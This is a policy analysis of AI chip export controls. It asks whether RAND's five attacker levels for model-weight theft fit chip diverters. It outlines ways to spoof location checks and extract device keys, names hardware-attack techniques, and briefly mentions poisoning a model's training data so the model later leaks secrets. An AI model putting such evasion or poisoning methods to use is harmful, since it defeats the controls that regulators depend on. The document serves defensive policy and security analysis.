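# Grading the attackers behind AI chip diversion: do the capacity levels used for model-weight security transfer?

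## What is chip diversion, and why grade the people behind it?

Chip diversion means moving an export-controlled computer chip to a place or user that the exporting government has not authorised. Much of the known traffic is in US-designed AI chips going to China. A diverter is anyone who moves such a chip or keeps it working afterwards. This may be a reseller with a false invoice, a shell company set up to place one order, or a state body with its own laboratories. US lawmakers are considering rules that would require exporters to be able to check where their chips are. How strong those checks need to be depends on who is trying to defeat them.

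### The chips and the controls

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for drawing images but also suit AI. Data centres wire thousands of them together to train a model and then to run it. Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. Weights are stored as a file, so a thief can copy them over a network while the owner keeps the original. A chip is a physical object that someone must ship, house, power and cool, and whoever has it can open it up.

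Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, dates the present controls to 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, began to limit China's and some other countries' access to advanced chips made with US inputs and technology. The controls do not cover every fast chip. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorted more than 900 products under the Biden-era rules, using three criteria given in CSET's *A Growing Yard*: the chip's total performance, its performance density (roughly, performance for its size), and whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centres.

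The export rules have changed since then. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, examine the US decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which they expect to help Chinese firms train leading models in the short term. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the US allows H200 sales case by case, and Congress is close to barring sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months. Whether a chip has been diverted therefore depends on whether the company holding it was permitted to have it, which can't be determined from the chip model and country alone. For example, one company in Shanghai may have an H200 lawfully while another has a diverted one.

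Few of these chips go straight from designer to user. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), describes a chain in which a US company designs the chip and a factory outside the United States makes it. The chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the organisation that will use it. Each sale is a chance to divert the chip, and manufacturing abroad makes it much harder for US law enforcement to notice or step in.

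BIS catches some of this using trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own admissions and visits to foreign buyers. Smugglers have still diverted hundreds of thousands of chips, Tavenner writes, though Feldgoise cautions that nobody knows exactly how many have reached China. He thinks BIS can't stop every shipment and should realistically aim to find and break up large rings. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* partly blames the bureau's very thin resources. BIS also has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

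### Checking where a chip is

Location verification means checking whether an exported chip is where its owner says it is. Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen reviewed five categories of methods in October 2026. Three are inspections, in which an inspector visits, the owner mails the hardware in, or the owner shows it on video. The fourth is inventory software, and the fifth is geolocation, which can use GPS satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or the time signals take to reach the chip and return. CSET calls this last method ping-based location verification.

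The CSET team asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. As Feldgoise told Tavenner, only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria. Every other method falls short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy. The team recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets all four criteria.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains why timing suits export control better than GPS. GPS can place a device to within 3 to 100 metres, but its signals are unencrypted, and one research team faked them for about $200. Methods that rely on nearby networks are accurate to between 50 and 500 metres in most cities, but another researcher fooled one for less than $120. Timing is much harder to fake, though it is accurate only to between 10 and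 1,000 kilometres. That is often good enough for export control, where the question is usually which country the chip is in.

A ping-based check runs like this:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, typically a fresh random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its device key, a secret stored inside it, and sends the reply back.
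3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from a holder of that chip's key and is not a recording of an older one.
4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance in kilometres is 200 times the one-way travel time in milliseconds. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply after 8 milliseconds, the one-way time is at most 4 milliseconds and the chip is at most 800 kilometres away. The nearest point of mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip is not in mainland China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit grows to 3,000 kilometres and the check is inconclusive, because the chip might be in China or across town on a congested line.

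Replies are often slow even from chips that are where their owners say they are, because internet traffic seldom takes the direct route. IAPS cites an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A cautious regulator could calculate a chip's maximum distance using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, because no signal can travel faster. But more correctly located chips would then fail the distance test, perhaps more than half of them in IAPS's own trials with real landmark data.

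A cheat can always add delay, but that only makes a chip look as if it could be further away, so it does not help someone who has to show that a chip is near Kuala Lumpur. It is more useful to remove delay by leasing dark fibre, spare optical cable that carries his traffic without the detours and queues of the public internet. This cannot beat the physical limit on signal speed, but it can undermine location checks that assume ordinary internet delays, and it matters most near borders. IAPS gives the example of a chip in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad that is supposed to be in Gdansk, about 100 kilometres away in Poland, and estimates that the lease would cost very roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. A cheat could also take over the landmarks. In one study that IAPS cites, manipulating a third of the landmarks in use moved a device's apparent position by about 700 kilometres.

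Ping-based checks do well on cost. IAPS thought a software-only system could be set up and run for several years for under $1 million. The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. This is strong evidence about which method is more cost-effective, but weaker evidence about how much smuggling either would stop. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra trouble and expense would deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many. He also said that ping-based checks have serious limitations, and he would keep inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

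### Protecting the device key

A ping-based check depends on the device key staying inside the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract the key. The adversary could then copy it to an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer the landmark's pings while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The timing would look right because the computer replying really would be in Kuala Lumpur. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by measurable quirks of its hardware instead of a key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

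The more common answer is to protect the hardware against tampering, and engineers distinguish three kinds of protection. Tamper resistance makes physical interference difficult, for instance with a casing that is hard to open without destroying its contents. Tamper evidence makes interference leave visible traces, such as a broken seal, and helps only if somebody trustworthy later inspects the device. Tamper response makes the device erase its secrets or disable itself when it detects interference. For example, a fine wire mesh around a circuit can trigger the erasure of a key when a drill cuts through it.

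A single product can combine all three, and there is still no agreement on how much of each a data-centre chip should have. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US standards institute NIST work with industry to build on existing technical standards and improve the security of AI hardware in data centres.

### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal to require location verification is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version covered high-performance chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090. Exporters would have had to equip them with "chip security mechanisms" and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

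The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes it at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, but claims no legal expertise. The revised text gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on covered chips, while the original bill allowed 180 days. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits also qualify. Exporters would have to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted location, and when there is evidence of tampering or spoofing. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years to become mandatory, by Rehman's count, and the Secretary would not have to require them at all.

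The year allowed for the basic requirement looks workable. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that could be in place in about a year. According to a report in *MIT Technology Review*, relayed by Newsroom America, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking requirements were technically feasible, although the chip industry opposed the bill.

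The bill also limits what the government could demand. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document supporting the bill, quotes a clause under which nothing in the Act requires mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, and the clause gives kill switches and geofencing as examples. On a natural reading, the government could not require a tamper response that disables the whole chip. It is less clear whether the clause covers a response that only erases the device key, since the chip would still compute but could no longer prove where it is.

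As of 4 December 2026 the Act was not law, but it was probably about to become part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July the news item *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills in a package of amendments to the Senate's version. On 3 December Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) still listed location trackers among the measures before Congress. The same day Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures, and Faisal reports that his was the last approval the leaders needed to attach three export-control bills. The final text was not yet out, so its deadlines and definitions may differ from those in the committee's version.

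### Secure against whom?

The committee's text calls for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable", and CSET's list of criteria includes "secure". Neither term means much unless the attacker is specified, because a measure that stops an unskilled attacker may fail against a skilled one.

IAPS sorts adversaries into three classes, taken from earlier work by Aarne, Fist and Withers. A minimally adversarial owner, such as a US technology company under domestic rules, spends little on cheating and is very keen to avoid being caught, so basic security is enough. A covertly adversarial owner, such as an international shell company, will spend substantial sums but still wants to stay hidden, which IAPS thinks calls for exceptionally secure software or hardware. An openly adversarial owner, such as a hostile state's intelligence agency, will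 spend a great deal and does not care about being caught. For this class, IAPS asks for provably secure systems, a standard that very few real products of any complexity meet.

These differences affect how much protection costs. A reseller has a business to lose and usually employs nobody who can take a chip apart. A signed ping that runs in software may be enough to deter or expose him, and IAPS estimates that the whole system would cost less than many single shipments of chips. A state laboratory can spend months on one design, ruin a few chips while it learns, and then use what it has learned on the rest. Resisting that probably requires new protective hardware in every chip, including those sold to honest customers, and IAPS notes that manufacturers are reluctant to give up scarce space on the chip. Planning for a laboratory when the real opponent is a reseller wastes money on that hardware,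 while the opposite mistake leaves regulators accepting signatures as proof of location when the chips are somewhere else.

IAPS's classes are a start, but they don't include the figures for money, staff and time that an engineer needs to choose a level of protection. RAND, a US research organisation, has a scale with such figures for a related AI security problem, the theft of model weights. It grades potential attackers into five operational capacity (OC) levels, from an amateur with $1,000 to a top-priority state operation with $1 billion. No established scale exists for chip diverters, so RAND's is the obvious one to borrow. Whether it fits depends on what the five levels measure.

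## How does RAND's five-level scale for model-weight theft work?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), written to help AI companies prevent the theft of their most advanced models, grades both attackers and defenses on five levels. An operational capacity (OC) level describes the attacking operation: how many people take part, what they know, how long they have, how much they can spend, and what tools and access they start with. A security level (SL) is the set of protections that RAND judges necessary to withstand the OC level of the same number, so a company that fears OC3 attackers should aim for SL3.

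### The five grades of attacker

| Level | People and skill | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure | Prior access and state resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | None |
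| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million (an insider has much less) | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None for the syndicate, significant access for the insider |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast | State resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
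| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | Access developed over decades, plus the same state resources |

The titles are only examples of who might belong at each level, and the definitions take precedence. RAND also describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, so an attacker doesn't have to match any row exactly.

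The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5, so the top band is very wide. An operation with $50 million is well over the OC4 limit, so on money alone it counts as OC5, together with operations that can spend twenty times as much.

The scale grades individual operations rather than the organisations behind them. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks at random or gives a target low priority. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Knowing that a state is behind an attack therefore isn't enough to determine the attack's level, which also depends on how much the state wants that target.

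The budget also leaves out what the attackers already own. RAND warns that the start-to-finish cost of an attack can be misleading, because states build tools once and use them many times. If a state spends $500,000 developing a way to break into the Chrome browser and uses it in twenty operations, the cost is $25,000 per operation. An OC4 operation with a $10 million budget can therefore draw on equipment and knowledge worth far more than that.

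### Why there is only one scale

Attackers differ in funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and access, and an attacker with more of one does not always have more of the others. RAND acknowledges this but still ranks them on a single scale, where each level by definition includes all the capacities of the levels below it.

RAND's scale grades attackers for a mostly practical reason. By 2024, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had published voluntary policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models. These policies often named the kind of attacker a model should withstand, but had no concrete plans for the security measures. Companies and policymakers who want to raise security in steps need a graded scale of attackers to defend against.

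RAND could instead have let each organisation work out its own requirements, as general frameworks such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework increasingly do. RAND thinks this is reasonable, and perhaps even better, when a company is mainly risking its own money. It works less well when a theft would harm the public, because two companies can both call themselves secure and mean very different things. But with fixed levels, a company may work through the list and overlook its own particular weaknesses. RAND intends readers to choose the level that best fits their attacker, then adjust the protections where the fit is poor.

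The single scale seems to fit least well at OC3. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget and no accomplices, yet he shares this level with a ten-person crime syndicate that has $1 million. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either requires similar investment. The two sets of defensive measures overlap only partly, and SL3 includes both. A company can therefore learn from OC3 roughly what it will have to spend, but little about what any one OC3 attacker can do. The grouping also means that SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

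### How the experts scored each attack

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, and six were prominent in the security industry. The others were two specialists in insider threats and four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations.

The researchers used these interviews and the published literature to compile 38 attack vectors, which are methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. They also included methods that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few for which several experts vouched that secret cases exist.

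The vectors fall into nine categories. Four are forms of ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

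The experts then estimated how likely each OC level was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, collected objections and held workshops to debate them. The final scores roughly reflect the centre of expert opinion and were not calculated as averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so some scores may rest on few opinions.

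These are seven of the 38 rows, with a last column that applies the rule described further below:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Protections start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
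| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

A score depends on several assumptions, and someone who borrows the scores for another problem takes on all of them.

- **A single operation.** The score is the chance that one operation succeeds. Repeated attempts raise the overall risk, as RAND points out. If an attack has a 15% chance, it scores 1, but ten independent attempts have about an 80% chance of producing at least one success.
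- **An average technology company as the victim.** Its security is roughly that of SL1. There is an exception for vectors aimed at a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, where the experts assumed that the victim has that defence.
- **The most capable attacker at that level.** This matters most at OC3, where an insider and a syndicate are good at different things. For bribery the score should reflect whichever of them would do best. (A note under the score table speaks of an "arbitrary" actor instead, so the experts may not all have had the same attacker in mind.)
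- **Feasibility at the time.** The scores describe 2024. The researchers marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly: all five that are specific to AI, along with social engineering and password cracking.

The experts also had to consider whether the attacker would accept the costs and risks. Military takeover scores only 1 for OC4, even though RAND notes that seizing a data centre is not too difficult for states, because the enormous cost and likely retaliation deter them. A low score can therefore mean that an attack is hard, unattractive, or both.

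Finally, an attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if several further steps remain.

### How the scores become protections

RAND treats an attack as feasible for an OC level if it scores above 1 at that level. Protections against the attack begin at the security level that matches the lowest OC level for which it is feasible. For example, bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so protections against it begin at SL3. Each security level also includes all the protections from the levels below it.

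The rule was only a starting point. The researchers went back to the experts several times, and they added measures so that one failure would not expose the weights. The resulting levels look like this:

| Level | What the protected system should achieve | Examples of added protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart OC1 | Multifactor authentication, fairly frequent software updates, basic security training |
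| SL2 | Likely thwart most OC2 operations | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Likely thwart OC3 | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely thwart most OC4 operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
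| SL5 | Plausibly claim to thwart most OC5 operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with physical access, eight independent layers |

SL5 has a weaker goal than the other levels because a company need only be able to claim plausibly that it is protected. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. RAND estimated in the report's summary that developing and installing the missing protections might take about five years.

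Several of the most important protections work because model weights are large. At SL3, for instance, a company can let researchers run any code they like on the weights as long as very little data can leave the machine. RAND's example is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, at which a thief would need about 285 years to extract a one-terabyte model. A compressed copy or part of the model might be enough for the thief, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. Extracting one-tenth of the data would still take more than 28 years. This kind of protection doesn't work for a device key, which is small enough to leak through the same connection in seconds.

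RAND offers the levels to security teams as information and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Fourteen senior staff members at AI companies helped shape the levels by giving interviews. Their participation shows interest from the industry, but it is not evidence that any particular company or government has adopted the levels.

### Following one physical attack through the scale

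The attack most relevant to diverted chips is the one that RAND calls penetration of physical hardware security. The target is a device built to keep secrets from someone who is holding it, such as a smartcard or a hardware security module, a specialised device that stores cryptographic keys. RAND gives four examples of how attackers get the secrets out:

- In a cold boot attack, they freeze the memory with liquid nitrogen, so that it keeps its contents for a while without power, and then restart the machine with special software that reads the keys.
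- In decapsulation, they remove the cover of a chip to copy its code or work out its design.
- In glitching, they disturb the chip's clock or voltage so that it makes mistakes, such as skipping an instruction.
- In laser fault injection, they fire a laser at a transistor while it is operating, which can open up restricted files.

OC1, OC2 and OC3 score 1, OC4 scores 2 and OC5 scores 3. A syndicate with ten professionals and $1 million thus has at most a 20% chance of success. A $10 million state operation has a 20–40% chance, and even a $1 billion operation has only a 40–60% chance. RAND explains that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the necessary expertise.

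The first score above 1 is at OC4, so protections begin at SL4. The SL4 measure that best matches this attack is confidential computing, in which a processor handles sensitive data inside a sealed-off area called a trusted execution environment. RAND wants this area to resist physical attack. It should also generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it, run only code that auditors have checked and signed, and output only the model's answers.

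In 2024 no company could fully meet this requirement on GPUs, because GPU confidential computing did not protect against physical attack. RAND still included it, qualified by "when available", because the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.

Much of the remaining physical protection at SL4 keeps people away from the hardware. Guards and electronic systems watch every entrance, so nobody can get in alone or with one accomplice without someone else's approval. Staff may not bring phones or laptops near the machines, and technicians remove antennas and fill USB ports with epoxy. These measures work only if the defender controls the building, which a chip exporter no longer does after delivery.

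The scores also depend on whether the attacker can reach the device, because experts had to account for any earlier steps the attack requires when they estimated his chances. Some of the difficulty in the score may therefore come from getting past the guards rather than from opening the hardware, but the published score does not separate the two.

Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a device's power use, radio emissions or sounds, have the same scores. Yet RAND also cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment, well within an OC2 budget. The scores can still be reasonable, because the $3,000 excludes the researchers' skill and time, and an experiment involves no guarded target or risk of arrest. But the example is a good reason not to treat the OC budgets as estimates of what attacks cost.

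Physical attacks account for much of the difference between states and criminals on this scale. RAND counts eight vectors that are infeasible up to OC3 and feasible above it, though its score table shows nine. Four of the nine involve physical access: hardware penetration, evading physical access controls, armed break-in and military takeover. A fifth, side-channel attacks, often requires being near the device. If RAND has overestimated how hard these attacks are, OC3 and OC4 differ less than the scores suggest.

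### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied much more on physical access, unusual access to data or networks, supply chain attacks and human intelligence. Side-channel attacks and ready access to large numbers of unknown software flaws were among the most disputed vectors. The experts also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The scores for physical attacks by states, which matter most for chips, are therefore among the least certain in the report.

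Experts disagreed about the protections in the same way. Most accepted the lists for SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they argued over details. For the top two levels, some thought SL3 protections would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures would slow down a company's own work. Some experts said weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people at most had access to them, and others called restricting access that much unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. They also argued over limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others both ineffective and harmful to legitimate users.

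The experts firmly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that confidential computing would be a major improvement, feasible in the near term. Both points also matter for chips.

If the scores are wrong, RAND thinks it is prudent to assume that they are too low. Many state operations never become public, and those that do have often gone undetected for years. States have also used entirely new methods years or decades before anyone else discovered them. The scores may also be too low because most of the analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. A company will find it much harder to protect them if it is based in a country whose intelligence services openly use state power on their own soil. This situation is a special case for weights but may be normal for chips smuggled into China.

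### How RAND adapted the scale to a new target

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to algorithmic insights instead of weights. These are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads, and a valuable one may be short enough to explain in a phone call.

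The new report keeps the 2024 definitions of the attacker levels, OC1 to OC5, and the nine categories of attack. The researchers reviewed the list of attacks again with 20 experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the others contributed remotely. The researchers later sought comments on their draft from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The new list has 44 vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 38 as inherited and six as new: spying from outside a building, spying from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing people out in conversation, risks from former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. But the list changed more than that, because only about 30 of the 2024 vectors remain under a similar name. The missing ones include password cracking and model distillation (training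 a copycat model on another model's answers). Some vectors counted as inherited, such as seduction and the removal of storage devices, had no entry of their own in 2024.

The researchers also collected new scores, using a somewhat different method. Each expert answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible, and the team converted the totals to the five-point scale. Some scores changed a lot. In 2024, attacks through third-party code that a company builds into its own software scored 1 for OC1. In 2026, software supply chain attacks scored highly at every level, including OC1. The new target may explain some of this change, but so may the different experts, the different method and the two years in between. Still, the same attackers can receive very different scores when the problem changes.

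The team then wrote new protections, which it calls insight security levels to distinguish them from the levels for weights. They divide knowledge into compartments so that no single employee can give everything away. At level 2, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 has formal compartments with lists of who may enter, and level 4 separates them with encryption. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

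The experts also disagreed about physical security. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing and shielding against leaked signals were necessary or worth the cost, but most from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against states.

This is a useful precedent for chips, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues changed the attacks, the scores and the protections without having to redefine the attackers. But it is a fairly easy case, because weights and insights are both secrets that belong to the defender, who decides where to keep them and who can access them. An exported AI chip sits in its owner's building, and the owner may be the attacker.

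## Which of the scale's assumptions fail when the attacker owns the chips?

RAND's five levels describe attackers who start outside a company and try to get in. A diverter already has the chip, so the levels include some obstacles to weight theft that he doesn't face. They also leave out the difficulty of keeping chips running. A thief who copies a model's weights once has them for good, but a diverter usually wants hundreds or thousands of chips to keep working for years.

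### Access comes with the purchase

RAND assumes that attackers at OC1 and OC2, and the crime syndicate at OC3, have no prior access. A diverter has complete access to the chips, whatever his budget. He can open the server, change the chip's voltage and temperature, attach probes to its power supply and watch what happens. If he has a few hundred chips, he can ruin several and still have most of them.

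*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats attacks by a chip's owner as a different kind of threat from attacks on software, because the owner physically possesses the device. Engineers designed the existing security features of AI chips for cloud machines that several customers share. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) found that manufacturers don't typically design commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that much work on chip security has aimed to protect a device's users, but a chip that reports on its owner has to withstand attacks by that owner.

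RAND's score for penetrating hardware doesn't separate getting access to a device from breaking into it, so it is hard to tell how much owning the chip helps an attacker. Buying an AI chip probably doesn't bring an amateur much closer to extracting its device key. A team of ten experienced professionals who own the chip may be a good deal closer than RAND's score of 1 for OC3 implies.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts adversaries into three tiers, and its descriptions fit this guess. Weaker adversaries mostly look for logical flaws, such as poorly protected firmware or mistakes in the code that validates a licence. Physical attacks become realistic for stronger adversaries, but they are "selective rather than industrial", which presumably means a few chips at a time.

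The necessary skill may also be getting easier to acquire. O'Gara and colleagues note that scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, are becoming cheaper. So are focused ion beams, which can remove or add material on a finished chip. But circuits are also shrinking and chips have more layers of wiring, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the part he wants. The net effect for AI chips is uncertain, because much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts.

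A small diverter resembles RAND's OC3 insider, who also has significant access and may have little expertise. But RAND's insider works in a building where his employer can watch him, and a diverter who owns the chips does not, so treating every small diverter as an OC3 insider would not fix the scale.

### Nobody watches the workshop

Much of RAND's advice is about noticing an attack in progress. Besides logging access to the weights, a company at SL3 runs automated detection of unusual behaviour, searches its premises for unauthorised devices and sets up decoys for intruders. A thief has to avoid all of this, because a company that notices him early enough can stop the theft.

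A diverter can fail repeatedly without anyone knowing, so a low chance of success on each chip may not stop him. Suppose an attack works on 15% of the chips he tries it on and ruins the rest. RAND would give a 15% chance its lowest score. But a diverter who keeps trying will ruin between five and six chips, on average, for every one he gets into. At an illustrative $25,000 a chip, that is about $140,000 of hardware. A well-funded laboratory could easily accept that loss to learn how the chip worked, although nobody would want to process a whole shipment that way.

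The remaining protection is whatever the manufacturer built into the chip. Tamper response still works in a locked workshop because it doesn't depend on anyone inspecting the chip. Tamper evidence is much less useful there because someone has to check for it. CNAS recommended tamper evidence as a promising next step and thought it could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware, but a smuggler in Shenzhen is unlikely to let a US inspector into the workshop.

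The scale also assumes that the attacker has limited time. RAND gives an OC1 attacker several days and an OC2 attacker several weeks, but the owner of a chip can work on it for as long as it is worth running. If he needs to appear compliant, his deadline is the next location check. A draft rule in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga) suggests monthly verification as an example. Under that rule, someone who moves his chips before he can forge their replies to location checks would have about a month until the first missed reply. He could avoid that deadline by practising on chips that are still in their permitted location and moving the rest once the method works.

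### One copy of the weights, thousands of chips

RAND scores single operations, which makes sense when one copy of the weights is enough. One success may be worth very little to a chip diverter. If he extracts the device key from one of 8,000 chips, he can fake that chip's location, but the other 7,999 would still fail a location check. He needs a method he can repeat cheaply, and RAND's scores don't measure the cost of repeating an operation.

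Chip designers can make an attacker repeat the physical work of unlocking on every chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) considers a state that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Its design spreads thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so an attacker who wants to physically remove the blocks has to make thousands of high-precision edits per chip. A state laboratory might manage this for a single chip it wanted to study, but would find it much harder for a data centre full of them.

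The protection is weaker for some other rules on AI hardware. For example, O'Gara and colleagues discuss limits on how many chips can work together. An attacker could get most of the benefit of breaking such a limit by dividing a large training job among several permitted clusters and compromising only the few devices that pass results between them. Location checks avoid this weakness because each chip's location is verified separately.

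A diverter's success may also be temporary. CNAS proposes a security module that blocks a chip from operating unless its firmware is up to date, so the manufacturer could fix a flaw and force the owner to install the fix. Rohlf (2024), who is sceptical of such mechanisms, doubts that patching will be so straightforward when an adversary holds the hardware. How far he is right probably depends on whether the chip needs anything from outside to keep running. An owner has no reason to update a chip that can run indefinitely on its old firmware, but if the chip needs a new licence every month, the manufacturer can withhold the licence until the owner updates.

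### The attacker wants a false answer or a working chip

RAND's scores concern theft and explicitly exclude whether someone can alter the model (integrity) or put it out of service (availability). Integrity is the main concern for a location check, because the diverter wants to give the regulator a false answer.

O'Gara and colleagues identify three targets in a ping-based check: the response times, the landmark servers, and the chip with its key. Only an attack on the chip normally involves stealing a secret from the hardware, and even then the secret is just a means of producing a false answer. A diverter who leases a faster line leaves the chip alone. He may not even need the line or any hacking, only some knowledge of geography. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a think tank's criticism of chip tracking, points out that users of smuggled chips could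 put them where the location estimate is ambiguous.

An operating licence presents the attacker with a different set of tasks. In the kind that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a provider issues a digital permit for a certain amount of computation. A meter in the chip counts the work, for instance by counting clock cycles, and the chip stops or slows down when the permit runs out. The diverter wants the chip to keep running, and he has several ways to try:

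- He can forge a permit. To prevent this, the provider signs each permit with a private key, and the chip checks the signature.
- He can use an old permit again. A number that goes up with each new permit lets the chip recognise and reject old ones.
- He can copy a permit to another chip, unless the permit names the one chip it is for.
- He can tamper with the meter so that it undercounts, or disable the circuit that slows the chip down.

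*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* adds that an attacker who owns the chips might rewrite his software to use only the parts of the chip that no security block controls. RAND's table has no scores specifically for these attacks. Grading diverters would require scoring each one separately for each security mechanism, since a person who can't extract a device key may still find a mistake in the licensing code.

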